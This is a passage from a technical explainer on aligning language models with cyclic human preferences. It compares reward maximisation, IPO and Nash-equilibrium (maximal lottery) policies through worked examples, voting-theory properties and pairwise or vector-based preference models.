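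Dong and colleagues conclude that very small and very large embeddings can both be worse than one in between. In this example, however, the total falls with each added distinction. More generally, added distinctions cannot raise the total if the rewards are the best possible, because a model that can tell two responses apart can still give them the same score. The disadvantage of a large embedding must therefore come from something else, such as limited data, imperfect training, or the bounds that Dong and colleagues place on the size of reward differences. They tested their theory on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot dialogues. Agreement cost rose with embedding size, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

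Agreement cost can rise without a cycle. The three responses with win rates of 55%, 55% and 95% have no cycle, but their agreement cost is 0.070, almost twice that of the ten raters.

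## Which policy is best when preferences cycle

If Bradley–Terry described raters exactly, the response with the highest reward would also beat every other response in head-to-head comparison, and everybody would agree on the best policy. With cyclic preferences, "best" can mean at least four different things:

- **Highest expected reward:** the policy whose responses get the highest average score from a fitted reward model.
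- **Highest win rate against a fixed opponent:** the policy that raters most often prefer to some other policy, which the developer chooses in advance.
- **Condorcet winner:** the policy that always gives the response that beats every other response.
- **Equilibrium policy:** a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

When all pairs are equally common in the ten raters' data, the policy that maximises reward selects C, although six of the ten prefer B to C.

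### Beating a fixed opponent

In 2023, Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed a method that needs neither a reward model nor the Bradley–Terry assumption. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) maximises

(win rate against a fixed policy μ) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the solution. It has the same form as the solution for reward maximisation, but the factor for each response is exp(w/β), where w is that response's win rate against μ. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accordingly describes IPO as ordinary RLHF with the win rate against the reference policy as the reward.

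IPO maximizes a win rate, which can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect. Training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/β), where β is the weight on the penalty. Under Bradley–Terry, if raters always choose A over B, the gap in reward is infinite, and no KL penalty can keep the probability of B from falling to zero.

But a response's win rate against a fixed opponent is still a single number, so IPO can't represent a cycle either. Its training loss shows what happens instead. Each training pair contains two responses drawn from μ. For a chosen response w and a rejected response l, IPO measures how far training has moved the log-odds between them,

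h = log[π(w) / π(l)] − log[π_ref(w) / π_ref(l)],

and penalises the squared distance between h and 1/(2β). If raters choose A over B with probability p, a share p of the labels pulls the change in A's log-odds over B towards 1/(2β), and the rest pull it towards −1/(2β). The average target is therefore (p − ½)/β. With β = 0.1, the targets for the ten raters are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for C over A.

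These targets add up to 4, but changes in log-odds around a cycle must add up to 0. If all pairs are equally common, the best compromise is −0.33, −0.33 and 0.67, which misses every target by 1.33. If the reference policy gives the three answers equally often, the trained policy gives C 45% of the time, B 32% and A 23%. As the penalty gets weaker, the policy converges on C, as it does under Bradley–Terry.

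Munos and colleagues proved that a fitted Bradley–Terry model correctly predicts every response's win rate against the policy that generated the pairs, so its rewards rank responses by that win rate. IPO ranks them the same way if it uses the same pairs, which is why the two methods agree.

The result therefore depends on the opponent. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) treats the source of the pairs and the reference policy as separate choices that each affect what IPO learns. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* that IPO offers no guarantee against stronger policies, because the opponent never changes during training.

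### Every single answer loses to another

A Condorcet winner would beat every other answer, but the ten raters' preferences don't produce one. Each answer loses to one of the others, so every deterministic policy (one that always gives the same answer to this prompt) can be beaten.

Replacing the opponent with the latest policy doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the policy starts by always giving A, and each new version is the best reply to the one before:

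1. Against A, the best reply is C, which wins 70% of comparisons.
2. Against C, the best reply is B, which wins 60%.
3. Against B, the best reply is A, which wins 60%.

Each new version clearly beats the one before it, but after three rounds the policy is back at A. Fitting a new reward model to the latest policy's answers in each round can produce the same loop.

Some cycles don't affect which policy is best. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses. The first beats the second with 51% of choices, the second beats the third with 51%, and the third beats the first with 54%. The fourth beats all three, with 53%, 52% and 51%. No scalar reward can match all these majorities, but a developer who wants an unbeaten policy can use the fourth response. A response that beats all the others, called a Condorcet winner, is missing only when a cycle involves the best responses.

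### A game between two copies of the policy

Suppose two copies of a policy compete, and a rater chooses between one response from each. Each copy chooses a probability distribution over responses to maximise its own win rate, without knowing which response the other will draw. Any gain for one copy is an equal loss for the other, because P(π ≻ π′) = 1 − P(π′ ≻ π).

In a Nash equilibrium of this game, neither copy can raise its win rate by changing its distribution while the other's stays the same. Munos and colleagues write the policy they are looking for as the solution of

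max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

For each policy π, we find the opponent that does best against it, then choose the policy with the highest win rate against its best opponent. We only need to check opponents that always give the same response, since the win rate against a mixture is an average of the win rates against its parts.

No policy can guarantee more than one half, because the opponent can always copy it and tie. What needs proof is that some policy guarantees one half. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which covers games where the players have opposed interests and finitely many options, and may choose among them at random. In such a game, the order of the maximum and minimum makes no difference:

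max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) = min over π′ of max over π of P(π ≻ π′).

Call this common value v. The rest of the proof uses the symmetry of the game:

1. Replace P(π ≻ π′) on the right-hand side with 1 − P(π′ ≻ π). The right-hand side becomes 1 − (max over π′ of min over π of P(π′ ≻ π)).
2. The expression in brackets is the left-hand side with the names of the two policies exchanged, so it also equals v.
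3. Therefore v = 1 − v, and v = ½.

The policy that achieves the maximum on the left wins at least half the time against every opponent. The proof does not require transitive preferences, so an equilibrium policy exists for any preference function over a finite set of responses.

The theorem requires that players be allowed to choose answers at random. If both players had to use deterministic policies, the left-hand side for the ten raters would be 40%, because B and C each lose 60–40 to their strongest opponent. The right-hand side would be 60%, because every answer loses to some other answer at least 60% of the time.

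### Solving a three-way cycle

We can calculate the equilibrium by hand for a cycle of three responses. Let a be A's margin over B, b be B's margin over C, and c be C's margin over A, where a margin is a win rate minus one half and all three are positive. The equilibrium policy must give each response some of the time, because any single response loses to another, and a mixture of two loses to whichever of them beats the other.

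Let p, q and r be the probabilities of A, B and C.

1. The policy's average margin is rc − qa against A, pa − rb against B, and qb − pc against C. In equilibrium none of these can be negative.
2. Against itself, the policy has an average margin of exactly zero. That figure is also the weighted average of the three margins in line 1, with weights p, q and r.
3. Since the weights are positive and no margin is negative, all three margins must be zero.
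4. Hence rc = qa, pa = rb and qb = pc, which gives p : q : r = b : c : a.

Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. For the ten raters, the margins are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A. The policy therefore gives A with probability 0.1/0.4 = 1/4, B with probability 0.2/0.4 = 1/2, and C with probability 0.1/0.4 = 1/4.

It ties with every answer:

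- against A: ¼ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.4 + ¼ × 0.7 = 0.5
- against B: ¼ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.5 + ¼ × 0.4 = 0.5
- against C: ¼ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.5 = 0.5

The best policy gives B most often, even though C has the highest reward. C beats A by the widest margin, so a policy that often gives A does badly against C. The policy needs B to make up for this, because only B beats C. An equal mixture of the three answers contains too little B and would lose to C 53% of the time.

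The table compares the policies that the four definitions select for the ten raters, if there is no KL penalty.

| Definition of "best" | Policy | Lowest win rate against any answer |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward, all pairs equally common | always C | 40% (against B) |
| Highest win rate against "always C" | always B | 40% (against A) |
| Highest win rate against "always B" | always A | 30% (against C) |
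| Condorcet winner | none exists | – |
| Equilibrium policy | A 25%, B 50%, C 25% | 50% |

Developers may still want to keep the policy near the reference policy. Munos and colleagues subtract a KL penalty from each player's win rate and prove that the resulting game has exactly one equilibrium. The equilibrium policy has the same formula as IPO's solution, with each response's probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(w/β), but here w is the response's win rate against the equilibrium policy itself. If the reference policy gives the three answers equal probability and β = 0.1, the ten raters' equilibrium is about 24% A, 39% B and 37% C. As the penalty weakens, this mixture approaches 25%, 50% and 25%, whereas reward maximisation and IPO converge on a single answer.

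### One idea with several names

The equilibrium policy is known in voting theory as a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras proposed it as a voting rule in 1965, to choose a winner at random when majorities cycle, and Peter Fishburn developed the theory in 1984. One lottery over candidates beats another if a random voter is more likely to prefer the candidate drawn by the first lottery to the candidate drawn by the second than the reverse. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats. Economists, political scientists, philosophers and computer scientists have since rediscovered the rule several times.

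Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) proposed a policy for cyclic preferences in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, motivated by web search. A search engine can mix two candidate rankings of documents and learn from people's reactions which ranking they prefer, but it gets no reliable absolute score for either. This is a dueling bandit problem: a learner repeatedly picks two actions, sees which one wins, and tries to find the best. Most earlier work had assumed that one action beats all the others. Dudík and colleagues instead looked for a way of choosing actions at random that wins at least half the time against any single action. They called this a von Neumann winner because von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that it exists.

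Munos and colleagues describe the same policy as the Nash equilibrium of a preference model, and Ma and colleagues note that maximal lotteries and von Neumann winners are the same thing. Each is a distribution, computed from a table of pairwise margins, whose average margin against any opponent is at least zero. The mathematics is the same whether the rows are candidates, search results or responses to a prompt.

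### When the equilibrium differs from the reward maximiser

If one response is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy always gives it. Any policy that sometimes gives another response would lose to the Condorcet winner more than half the time. Liu and colleagues prove that, if no two responses are exactly tied, a deterministic equilibrium exists only if there is a Condorcet winner. Without one, the equilibrium mixes at least three responses.

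If Bradley–Terry also holds, the response with the highest reward is the Condorcet winner, so reward maximisation and the equilibrium give the same policy. Finding that policy by playing a game then has no advantage in principle.

The equilibrium policy and the reward-maximising policy can differ even without a cycle. In the previous section's example, with win rates of 55%, 55% and 95%, the equilibrium policy always gives A, the Condorcet winner, while the reward-maximising policy gives B.

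It is harder to say how often there is no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues prove that if raters rank responses independently and every ranking is equally likely, the probability that a panel has a Condorcet winner approaches zero as the number of responses n grows. It falls roughly as 1/√n for three raters and roughly as 1/n for any even number of raters. They conclude that the equilibrium will usually be a mixture and so preserve minority preferences. Like their theorem about cycles, this result describes the votes of a small panel. Under the same assumptions, every pair would be tied across the whole population, so every policy would be an equilibrium and a mixture would be no better than a single response.

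### A small change in the population

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also responds more sensibly to small changes in who the raters are. The previous section mentioned their example of three groups of nearly equal size. Each group is indifferent between most of three responses X, Y and Z, but cares about one pair:

- group 1 always prefers Y to X
- group 2 always prefers X to Z
- group 3 always prefers Z to Y

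If the groups are equally large, each of these preferences holds in two thirds of the comparisons between its pair, and the equilibrium gives each response a third of the time. If group 1 instead has a share of 1/3 − ε and the other two have 1/3 + ε/2 each, the formula for three-way cycles gives X and Y a probability of 1/3 + ε/2 each, and Z a probability of 1/3 − ε.

With ε = 0.01, the equilibrium is 33.8% X, 33.8% Y and 32.3% Z. With ε = −0.01, it is 32.8% X, 32.8% Y and 34.3% Z. But without a KL penalty, the same change in ε makes the reward maximiser switch from always giving X to always giving Y.

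This stability depends on majorities that aren't close to a tie. If the share of raters who prefer A to B in our ten-rater example fell from 60% to 51%, the equilibrium would become 32% A, 65% B and 3% C. If it fell two more points, to 49%, B would beat both other answers, and the policy would have to give B every time. Ma and colleagues show that, with a suitable penalty, the equilibrium changes by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in the margins, which rules out such jumps. A KL penalty also smooths the switch in the reward-maximising policy, so the contrast that Munos and colleagues draw is sharpest when the penalty is weak.

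### A restricted choice of policies

Even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly, the policy with the highest expected reward may not be the one people prefer if the developer can't choose freely among all policies. Munos and colleagues give X a reward of 0, Y a reward of log 9 (about 2.20) and Z a reward of log 2 (about 0.69). Y beats X 90% of the time and Z 82%, and Z beats X 67%. If the developer can choose any policy, always giving Y is best by every definition.

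Suppose that the policy must give X exactly twice as often as Y. A strong KL penalty could have nearly this effect if the reference policy had that ratio and the policy were otherwise free to decide how often to give Z. The choice is then between always giving Z and gambling on Y, with mixtures in between:

1. The gamble gives X two thirds of the time and Y one third, so its average reward is 2.20/3 = 0.73. Always giving Z earns 0.69, so the gamble has the higher reward.
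2. Z beats the gamble with probability ⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × 2/11 = 50/99, or about 50.5%, so raters slightly prefer Z.

Bradley–Terry rewards are measured in log-odds, so improving an already excellent response can raise the average reward a great deal while hardly changing how often it wins. If the restriction required nine X for every Y, and Y's reward were 13.8 (odds of a million to one that raters prefer it to X), the gamble's average reward would be twice Z's, yet raters would prefer Z 60% of the time. Which policy is better in such cases depends on whether a larger reward means that raters like a response more or only that they agree more often, and choices between pairs can't settle this.

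Restrictions on the available policies can also create cycles between them, even when the responses have a perfect ranking. In an example that Munos and colleagues adapt from a dice puzzle, nine responses are numbered from 1 to 9, and raters always prefer the higher number. Policy A gives responses 2, 4 and 9 equally often, policy B does the same with 1, 6 and 8, and policy C with 3, 5 and 7. A beats B in five out of nine comparisons, B beats C by the same score, and so does C against A. The cycle wouldn't matter if a developer could always give response 9, but if only these three policies are available, each loses to another.

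Dudík and colleagues handle restrictions like this by treating each available policy as a single action. They make a table of the average result when any two policies compete across many situations. By the minimax theorem, there is a random mix of the available policies that none of them beats on average. In the dice example, this mix uses each policy a third of the time.

### Comparing whole trajectories

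The same reasoning applies to tasks with many steps, where each response is a trajectory of actions. Two copies of the policy each act in their own copy of the environment, and the rater compares the finished trajectories without scoring individual steps.

Reinforcement learning for such tasks usually assumes that each step has a reward and that a trajectory's value is the total. Such totals can't reproduce a cycle, because they give each trajectory a single number. Even when raters have a consistent ranking, there may be no per-step reward that matches it. Suppose a robot fetches two gloves in turn, and raters want one left and one right glove. At the second step, the reward should be higher for the glove that completes the pair. A reward that depends only on the glove fetched at that step can't do this, because which glove completes the pair depends on the first one. A reward that also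 depends on the first glove can, but it has to be designed around what raters look for in the whole trajectory.

We can prove that an equilibrium exists here by again treating each complete plan of action as one option. If the task has finitely many steps and possible actions, there are finitely many plans, and the minimax theorem guarantees a mixture of them that no other mixture beats. The policy has to choose a plan at the start and follow it to the end, because randomizing separately at each step can give a different result. For example, a robot fetching two gloves would always bring a pair if it chose between "left then right" and "right then left" at the start, but if it chose left or right at random each time, it would bring two gloves for the same hand half the time.

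A policy whose choices depend on its earlier actions can avoid this problem. Language models choose each token (a word or part of a word) based on everything they have written so far, so in principle they can produce any mixture of complete responses.

When the opponent is fixed, ordinary reinforcement learning can use each trajectory's win rate as the reward at the end of the task. In the game, that reward changes whenever the opponent does. Liu and colleagues show that a reward can represent any preferences, including cyclic ones, if it depends on the current policy as well as the response.

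## What the equilibrium policy guarantees and what it does not

For the ten raters, the equilibrium policy gives A 25% of the time, B 50% and C 25%. Anyone who receives A might object that seven of the ten prefer C to A. The arguments for the policy come mostly from voting theory, where it is called the maximal lottery. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) argue on these grounds that developers should use it instead of reward maximisation.

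### No rival wins more than half the time

This guarantee holds on average, before the policy draws an answer. After the draw, a majority always prefers some other answer. An opponent who could see the policy's answer before replying would win 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 62.5% of the time. The same opponent would win 60% of the time against a policy that always gave B or always gave C. So the guarantee covers a policy's average result over many comparisons with rivals that can't see its answers in advance. It applies to a developer comparing two models, but not to someone reading a single answer.

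The policy may also answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, object that this can be undesirable where users need consistency and reliability. A developer could partly fix this by computing the random draw from the text of the prompt. The same prompt would then always get the same answer, and the policy's mix of answers would still hold across many similar prompts. But two users who worded the same question differently could still get different advice.

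Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that raters' choices are enough to find the maximal lottery if indifferent raters choose at random. If these raters tend to pick whichever response comes first, developers have to randomise the order.

### The policy always gives a Condorcet winner

Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate this guarantee with five people choosing a colour. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each rival by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But red wins seven pairwise votes in total, blue six and green two, so red has the highest Borda score and gets the highest reward. In an experiment with a small language model and 2,048 simulated comparisons, reward maximisation produced a policy that almost always answered "red", while a method that searches for the equilibrium produced one that almost always answered "blue".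 The second method looked up the win rates in a table, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model can learn them from text.

Red is arguably the better answer, because nobody ranks it last, whereas two of the five people rank blue last. Defenders of the equilibrium can reply that red's lead depends on including green, which everyone ranks below red. Three of the five prefer blue to red, and when green is removed, reward maximisation chooses blue too, as the same experiment confirmed. The two sides disagree about whether people's rankings of green are evidence of how strongly they prefer red or blue. Two people put green between red and blue, which a defender of the Borda score can read as a sign that they strongly prefer red, while a defender of the equilibrium thinks it shows only where they rank green.

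The best-known result in favour of the second view is by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt, who in 2020 studied how a group might compare lotteries over options. They assumed that preferences between lotteries are continuous, convex and symmetric, along with some technical conditions. They proved that only one method then treats all members alike, respects unanimous preferences, and compares lotteries over some of the options without regard to the rest. This method puts the maximal lottery first. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method of ranking three or more single options meets similar requirements, unless one person dictates the result. Brandl and Brandt avoid his conclusion partly because they drop his requirement that the group's preferences be transitive.

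### Duplicates don't change the outcome

Language models can phrase the same answer in many ways, so a voting rule for responses should not depend on how many phrasings the raters see. The equilibrium policy meets this requirement. If raters see a second copy of C, the policy still gives A 25% of the time and B 50%, and the two copies share C's 25%.

Reward maximisation fails it. With one copy of each answer, C has the highest reward. If all pairs are equally common, the result changes as follows:

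- With three copies of B, the win rates add up to 2.1 for A, 2.0 for each B and 1.9 for C, so A has the highest reward.
- With three copies of C, they add up to 1.5 for A, 2.2 for B and 2.1 for each C, so B has the highest reward.

Adding copies of an answer to the comparison data can raise the scalar reward of answers that beat it. The equilibrium policy protects against this effect, but the protection is exact only for true duplicates, which every rater ranks next to each other. A paraphrase that some raters find clearer counts as a new response, so adding it can change the equilibrium. A KL penalty also weakens the protection, because an answer with many phrasings may start with a larger share of the reference policy's probability.

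### Nothing from outside the smallest dominant set

A text that beats every other possible text is unlikely to exist. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reply that a weaker condition still applies, which uses the Smith set, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside it. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, the Smith set might contain many good summaries, none of which beats all the others.

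The equilibrium policy never gives a response from outside this set. The equilibrium of the game restricted to the set at least ties with every response inside the set and beats every response outside it. A policy that sometimes gave an outside response would therefore lose to the restricted equilibrium more than half the time, so it could not be an equilibrium of the full game.

This guarantee can allow an answer that every rater thinks is worse than another. Suppose everyone places a fourth answer, D, immediately below C. All ten raters think D is worse than C, but D is in the Smith set because it beats A, which beats B, which beats C. The equilibrium policy still never gives D, although the guarantee would allow it, because the policy's mixture of A, B and C beats D 62.5% of the time.

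Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked how much these guarantees depend on using win rates as the payoffs in the game. They replaced each win rate t with a payoff Ψ(t) and assumed that no two responses are exactly tied. They proved two conditions:

1. The policy always gives a Condorcet winner, when one exists, if and only if Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for every t above ½ and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for every t below ½.
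2. If Ψ is continuous at ½, the policy stays inside the Smith set if and only if, in addition, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for every t.

The first condition is reassuring because a learned preference model can be wrong about the size of every majority and still lead to the Condorcet winner, as long as it gets the direction of each one right. The second requires the model's predictions for A over B and B over A to add up to 1. Shi and colleagues note that several models in use don't ensure this.

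Many different policies therefore satisfy both conditions. With log-odds as payoffs, the ten raters' equilibrium is 24.5% A, 51% B and 24.5% C. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the equilibrium gives each option a third, and the policy stays inside the Smith set. Only the original payoffs ensure that no rival beats the policy more than half the time, so the case for choosing the 25–50–25 mixture over the others depends on that guarantee.

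### Moving an answer up can make it rarer

In a three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the policy can give an answer less often after a rater moves it up. Suppose the tenth rater, who ranks the answers C, B, A, reports C, A, B instead. A now beats B 70% of the time, and the other two margins stay the same. The equilibrium becomes 20% A, 40% B and 40% C, which gives A less often than before even though no rater moved it down.

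The tenth rater also gains by lying, because their favourite, C, rises from 25% to 40% and their least favourite, A, falls from 25% to 20%. Reward maximisation also gives raters reasons to misreport, but under it, raising a response in someone's ranking never makes that response less likely to be chosen. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this property, monotonicity, as one that the Borda rule has and maximal lotteries lack.

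### A bare majority takes everything

If A and B are the only possible responses and 51% of raters prefer A, the equilibrium policy always gives A, but it switches entirely to B if that share falls to 49%. Kim and colleagues use this kind of near-tie to criticise both reward maximisation and the equilibrium.

A KL penalty makes this result less extreme. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and the penalty has weight β = 0.1, the policy gives A, the 51% majority's answer, 52.5% of the time. But the penalty doesn't generally make the policy give answers in proportion to their support. With the same weight, the policy gives a 90% majority's answer 98% of the time, and with β = 0.001 it gives even a 51% majority's answer almost always.

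The more serious complaint is that the 51% may hardly care while the 49% care a great deal. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how badly this can turn out. They give each rater a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and define a method's distortion as

distortion = (highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve) / (average utility of the method's policy),

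taking the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect. They assume that each rater chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model,

P(rater chooses x over y) = σ(s · (u(x) − u(y))),

where u is the rater's utility and s measures how reliably raters pick the response they value more. With unlimited comparisons, they prove these bounds for large s:

| Method | Without a limit on KL divergence | With a limit on KL divergence |
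|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | at least about s, at most of order s² | grows at least exponentially in s; no bound at all for some ways of sampling pairs |
| Equilibrium policy | about s/2 | about s/2 |
| Best possible, one comparison per rater | about s/2 | about s/2 |

With one comparison per rater and s = 5, the exact lower bound is 2.53, so no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best possible average utility. The equilibrium policy achieves the best possible guarantee, and reward maximisation does worse.

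These guarantees depend on raters choosing less consistently when they care less. Suppose 51% of raters value A at 0.1 and B at 0, and the other 49% value B at 1 and A at 0. B has the higher average utility (0.49 compared with 0.051). With s = 5, raters in the first group choose A only 62% of the time, while those in the second almost always choose B. B therefore wins 68% of all comparisons, and the equilibrium policy gives B. With s = 50, the first group almost always chooses A, so A wins 50.7% of comparisons and the policy always gives A. If raters are perfectly consistent, as in the example of the ten raters, the win rates don't reflect how strongly they feel.

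Real raters are inconsistent for other reasons too. Someone may reliably spot a misspelling they hardly care about, but hesitate between two long answers to a medical question they care about a great deal. The results of Gölz and colleagues are a good reason to prefer the equilibrium if inconsistency reflects indifference, but a weaker one if it reflects the difficulty of the comparison. They are also worst-case results, so we can't use them to compare the two methods on a typical population.

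### Minorities get no fixed share

When preferences cycle, the equilibrium policy mixes several answers, but the proportions need not match the share of raters who rank each answer first. Three of the ten raters rank A first, three rank B first and four rank C first, but the policy gives B half the time and C only a quarter.

Kim and colleagues propose that a policy should give each response a probability of at least some fixed positive fraction of the share of raters who rank it first. They prove that neither the Borda rule nor the maximal lottery satisfies this, however small the fraction. Picking a rater at random and giving that rater's favourite satisfies it perfectly, but pairwise data don't reveal how many raters favour each response. A different group of ten could have two raters with the ranking A, B, C, one with A, C, B, four with B, C, A and three with C, A, B. This group would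 have the same pairwise win rates as the original ten, but the first-choice shares for A, B and C would be 30%, 40% and 30% instead of 30%, 30% and 40%.

If the raters are consistent, these win rates imply that between 20% and 30% of them must rank A first, between 30% and 40% must rank B first, and between 30% and 40% must rank C first. The equilibrium gives B 50% and C 25%, both outside those ranges. Kim and colleagues estimate the possible shares in this way and build a policy whose probabilities are close to them, with a setting that adjusts the balance between proportionality and choosing the Condorcet winner.

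Changing the payoffs won't produce exact proportionality. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff based on learnable pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium matching a target policy that reflects the diversity of preferences, even when Bradley–Terry holds.

Proportional shares may not be what anyone wants, however. If 90% of users prefer A and 10% prefer B, a policy that randomly gives A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time satisfies 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them, while always giving A satisfies 90%. Users who prefer B still get A nine times out of ten. If they prefer B because it is false or dangerous, giving it even 10% of the time is too often.

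### Whether to serve a cycle at all

All of this takes the raters' preferences at face value. Many philosophers and economists regard a cycle in one person's preferences as a mistake, and the usual argument is the money pump, which Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes set out in 1955. Suppose that someone has A, and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A:

1. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a small fee, and the person accepts.
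2. The trader offers B in exchange for C and a fee, and the person accepts.
3. The trader offers A in exchange for B and a fee, and the person accepts.

The person has A again but has paid three fees. The trader could repeat this indefinitely, so, according to the argument, such preferences are irrational.

One objection is that a sensible person looks ahead. They would see that accepting B at the second step leads to accepting A at the third, and because they prefer C to A, they would stop at C after paying once. In 2000, Wlodek Rabinowicz described a longer series of offers that exploits even people with foresight, because the trader comes back after a refusal. Another objection is that the options may not stay the same from one trade to the next. Turning down a frank answer for a tactful one may feel different from turning it down for a detailed one, and if so, "having A" means different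 things in different pairs. Even if the argument succeeds, it only shows that something is wrong with the set of preferences and doesn't identify which of the three to give up, so a developer who accepts it still has no reason to choose C over B.

When one rater's preferences form a cycle, it seems reasonable to show the rater all three answers together and ask again. The same goes for cycles in an AI judge that result from the order of the responses. The developer should correct such errors before looking for an equilibrium.

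The argument doesn't apply to a group of consistent people who disagree. Each of the ten raters has a ranking and would turn down at least one of the three trades. A committee of the ten could still lose money if it voted on every trade and paid from a common fund, since the votes would be 7–3, 6–4 and 6–4 in favour. The loss would come from deciding by a series of majority votes. No member has made a mistake, and further reflection needn't change anyone's mind. A committee that agreed in advance to draw from the 25–50–25 lottery and keep the result would have no reason to pay for a different lottery, because none beats it. But it would have to stick to the agreement after the draw, when a majority would again want to trade.

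### Other ways out

Disagreement between people leads to a cycle only if they must all get the same answer. The table compares several policies for the ten raters, counting a tie as half a win.

| Approach | What the raters get | Chance that a rater gets their favourite | Lowest win rate against any single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | always C | 40% | 40% |
| Equilibrium policy | A 25%, B 50%, C 25% | 32.5% | 50% |
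| Favourite of a random rater | A 30%, B 30%, C 40% | 34% | 47% |
| Separate policies | each group's own favourite | 100% | 80% |
| Two answers to choose from | B and C | 70% | 70% |
| Leader's first answer | always B or always C | 30% or 40% | 40% |

Separate policies for each group look best, and they also avoid giving a minority its preferred answer only occasionally. But, as Kim and colleagues point out, group membership is often unobservable. Cai and Zheng (2026) add in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that training a model for every user would be prohibitively expensive. Some decisions also have to be the same for everyone, such as whether a chatbot should explain how to make a weapon, because the answer affects people other than the user.

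Cai and Zheng instead have one model offer k answers and let the user choose. They prove that a suitable policy, sampled k times, wins at least k/(k + 1) of the time against any policy that gives one answer, and that no method can guarantee more in general. Repeated samples from one policy cannot guarantee more because the rival may draw from the same policy. Each of the k + 1 answers is then equally likely to be the user's favourite, so the rival wins 1/(k + 1) of the time. The proof that this rate is achievable uses a game with k + 1 players, each trying to give the answer the user likes best. When k = 1, this is the ordinary two-player game.

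Sampling the ordinary equilibrium policy several times can be useless by comparison. If 51% prefer A to B, every sample is A, and a rival that gives B still wins 49% of the time. This is less of a problem for the ten raters because their equilibrium is a mixture. Two samples from it differ 62.5% of the time. Deliberately offering B and C is better still, because only the three raters who rank A first would prefer A to both.

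The guarantee improves slowly with the number of answers. Reaching 90% takes nine answers, and someone has to read them. The theory also assumes that users have consistent rankings or choose with simple random variation around fixed values. The guarantee is better suited to requests for a poem or a holiday plan than to a task in which an AI agent must act once.

Pásztor and colleagues offer the answers one after another. In their game, a Leader gives an answer, and a Follower sees it and replies with one that raters should prefer. The Leader chooses the answer that holds up best against the reply. For the ten raters, the Leader can always give B or always give C. Its answer needn't vary, but the guarantee falls from 50% to 40% because the opponent can now see what it has to beat. (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use a similar game for a different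 purpose, to find comparisons that preference models get wrong.)

The Follower is useful when someone rejects the first answer. Starting from B, it gives A and then C, so each of the ten raters sees their favourite within three answers. Three independent samples from the equilibrium policy would include that favourite only 67% of the time. The trader in the money pump offers these same swaps, and a majority approves of each one. A user with a consistent ranking can stop at their favourite, but someone whose own preferences cycle could keep asking for improvements indefinitely.

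## Preference models that can represent cycles

To find an equilibrium policy, a developer needs the probability that raters prefer any response to any other. If those probabilities come from a Bradley–Terry model, the equilibrium is the reward-maximising policy, which for the ten raters always gives C. The equilibrium is the 25–50–25 mixture only if the preference model can represent the cycle.

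### Reading both responses together

The simplest solution is a pairwise preference model, a language model that takes the prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that raters prefer the first. Its predictions for different pairs don't have to follow a single ranking, so it can represent any cycle. Munos and colleagues used such a model to compare summaries. They prompted it to act as an expert rater and output 1 or 2, and trained its raw score for one output token to predict the preference.

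One disadvantage of pairwise models is the extra computation. A reward model scores K responses in K passes, but a pairwise model needs K(K − 1)/2 passes to compare every pair, which is 10 for five responses and 4,950 for a hundred. Each pass also processes two responses instead of one.

The other disadvantage is that the model's output can depend on the order of the responses, as it can with AI judges. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, explain that language models don't process the two positions symmetrically. Shuffling the order during training helps, but they report that the output remains highly asymmetric. A model might give A a 65% chance of beating B when A comes first, and B a 45% chance of beating A when B comes first, which adds up to 110%. Averaging over both orders gives A 60% and B 40%, but requires running the model twice per pair. Without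 a correction like this, the equilibrium policy may give responses from outside the Smith set.

### A vector for each response

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, the General Preference Model (GPM), reads each response separately, as a reward model does, but gives it several numbers instead of one:

1. A language model reads the prompt and one response, and outputs a vector with an even number of coordinates. Each successive pair of coordinates is called a block.
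2. For responses X and Y, each block contributes x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ to the score, where x₁ and x₂ are X's coordinates in that block and y₁ and y₂ are Y's.
3. A separate part of the model reads only the prompt and sets a weight for each block. The score s(X ≻ Y) is the weighted sum of the contributions.
4. The logistic function turns the score into a probability: P(X ≻ Y) = σ(s(X ≻ Y)).

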